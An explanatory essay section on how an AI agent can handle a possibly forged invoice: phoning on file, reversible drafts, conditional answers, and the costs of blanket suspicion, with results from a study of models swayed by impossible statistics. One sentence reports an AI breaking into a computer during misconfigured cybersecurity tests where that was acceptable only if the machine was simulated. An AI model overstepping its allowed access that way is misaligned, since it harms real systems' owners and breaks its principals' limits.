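### Between paying and refusing

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but an agent usually has other options, the most useful of which is to ask somebody. Suppose that phoning Harrow on a number already in the furniture maker's files costs €10 of a clerk's time and always gives the right answer before the fee is due. The agent then pays only if the invoice is genuine, so the expected gain from calling is *p* × *G* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the call. Calling is better than doing nothing if *p* is above *c* / *G*, and better than paying without a call if *p* is below 1 − *c* / *L*.

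For the €10,000 invoice, those limits are 5% and 99.9%. The agent should have someone make the call at any probability of genuineness between them, so it hardly matters whether it estimates 80% or 95%. Real calls are not perfectly reliable, and a clerk who dials a number taken from the letter itself could reach the thief.

If nobody can answer yet, the agent can take a reversible step. It could enter the payment as a draft for Friday, which a clerk could delete if it turned out to be wrong. If deleting it costs €20 and a genuine invoice still saves the €200 fee, the threshold is only 9%. This works only if a clerk checks the draft before Friday. Otherwise a fraudulent payment would still go out, and bank transfers are hard to reverse.

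An agent can also give a conditional answer, such as "If Harrow sent this, all future payments should go to the new account, but I can't tell whether Harrow sent it." A chatbot can do the same with news from after its training cutoff by explaining what would follow if the report is true. The user can then use the agent's work without accepting its guess about where the document came from.

When the agent passes its work on, it should record exactly what it left unchecked. It should write "Account number not compared with the supplier list" rather than just "unverified", so that a clerk knows what to do next.

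Sometimes the agent doesn't need to decide whether a document is genuine, because the same action is right either way. Suppose an email that appears to come from Harrow's website warns that somebody has stolen the furniture maker's password. Changing the password is sensible even if the email is fake, as long as the agent goes to the site directly instead of using the link in the email. Similarly, the agent can check whether the hinges arrived, which the furniture maker needs to know before paying anyone.

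An action can work whether or not the document is genuine without being acceptable in both cases. The bank will pay the invoice whether the account belongs to Harrow or a thief. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, breaking into a computer worked whether it was real or simulated, but it was acceptable only if the computer was simulated. To check that an action is acceptable either way, the agent can ask whether the furniture maker would want it done if the document were genuine, and whether they would still want it done if the document were forged.

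### What suspicion costs

Making an agent suspicious of everything mostly harms honest senders, because most documents are genuine. Models looking for invented news, for example, flagged nearly half of the real articles.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether instructions could make models suspicious of the right things. The models read a workplace chat in which one of four sources disagreed with the other three about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate, and then gave their own estimate. The dissenting source supported its figure with statistics that were either valid or impossible. One impossible claim was that a survey of 2,400 customers had measured the rate to within 0.06 percentage points. The models could usually spot that flaw when they reviewed the claim by itself, but in the chat they gave the impossible statistics nearly as much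 weight as valid ones.

A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically made no meaningful difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for, which a developer would rarely know in advance. Here 0 means that the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means that it matched the lone source:

| Model | Impossible statistics | With checklist | Valid statistics | With checklist |
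|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Sonnet's trust in valid statistics, for example, fell from 0.72 to 0.42. But their conclusion is too strong, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost hardly any trust in the valid ones. A more realistic instruction, to verify that each source's numbers were consistent, clearly widened the gap only for Opus. Specific checks can therefore help, but only if somebody knows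 what to check.

Suspicion also affects some honest people more than others. Lackey's *Norms of Credibility* (2018) discusses credibility deficits, in which a listener gives a speaker less credit than the evidence warrants. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth) argues that this is an injustice when the cause is prejudice about the speaker's identity. An agent that distrusts unusual English would delay payments to a small foreign supplier more often than to a large firm with a polished template, even though a thief can copy the template.

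The best argument for suspicion is that default trust encourages forgers. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes how. If a judge assumes honesty unless something looks wrong, a liar only has to remove whatever looks wrong, and a language model that rewrites the whole statement can remove many of these signs at once. People who rewrote statements by hand made 53% of lies look truthful and 52% of truths look like lies, so the advantage in disguising lies seems to depend on who does the rewriting.

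The reply is right about trust, but a more suspicious reader doesn't solve the problem. If a forged €10,000 invoice costs a thief €5 to make and send, the thief profits as long as more than one in 2,000 gets paid. An agent that stops 99% of forgeries by reading closely still pays one in 100, so forging remains very profitable. If the furniture maker instead phones the number already on file whenever a supplier changes its bank details, the thief has to control Harrow's phone as well as write a good letter. An honest supplier loses only a few minutes answering the call.
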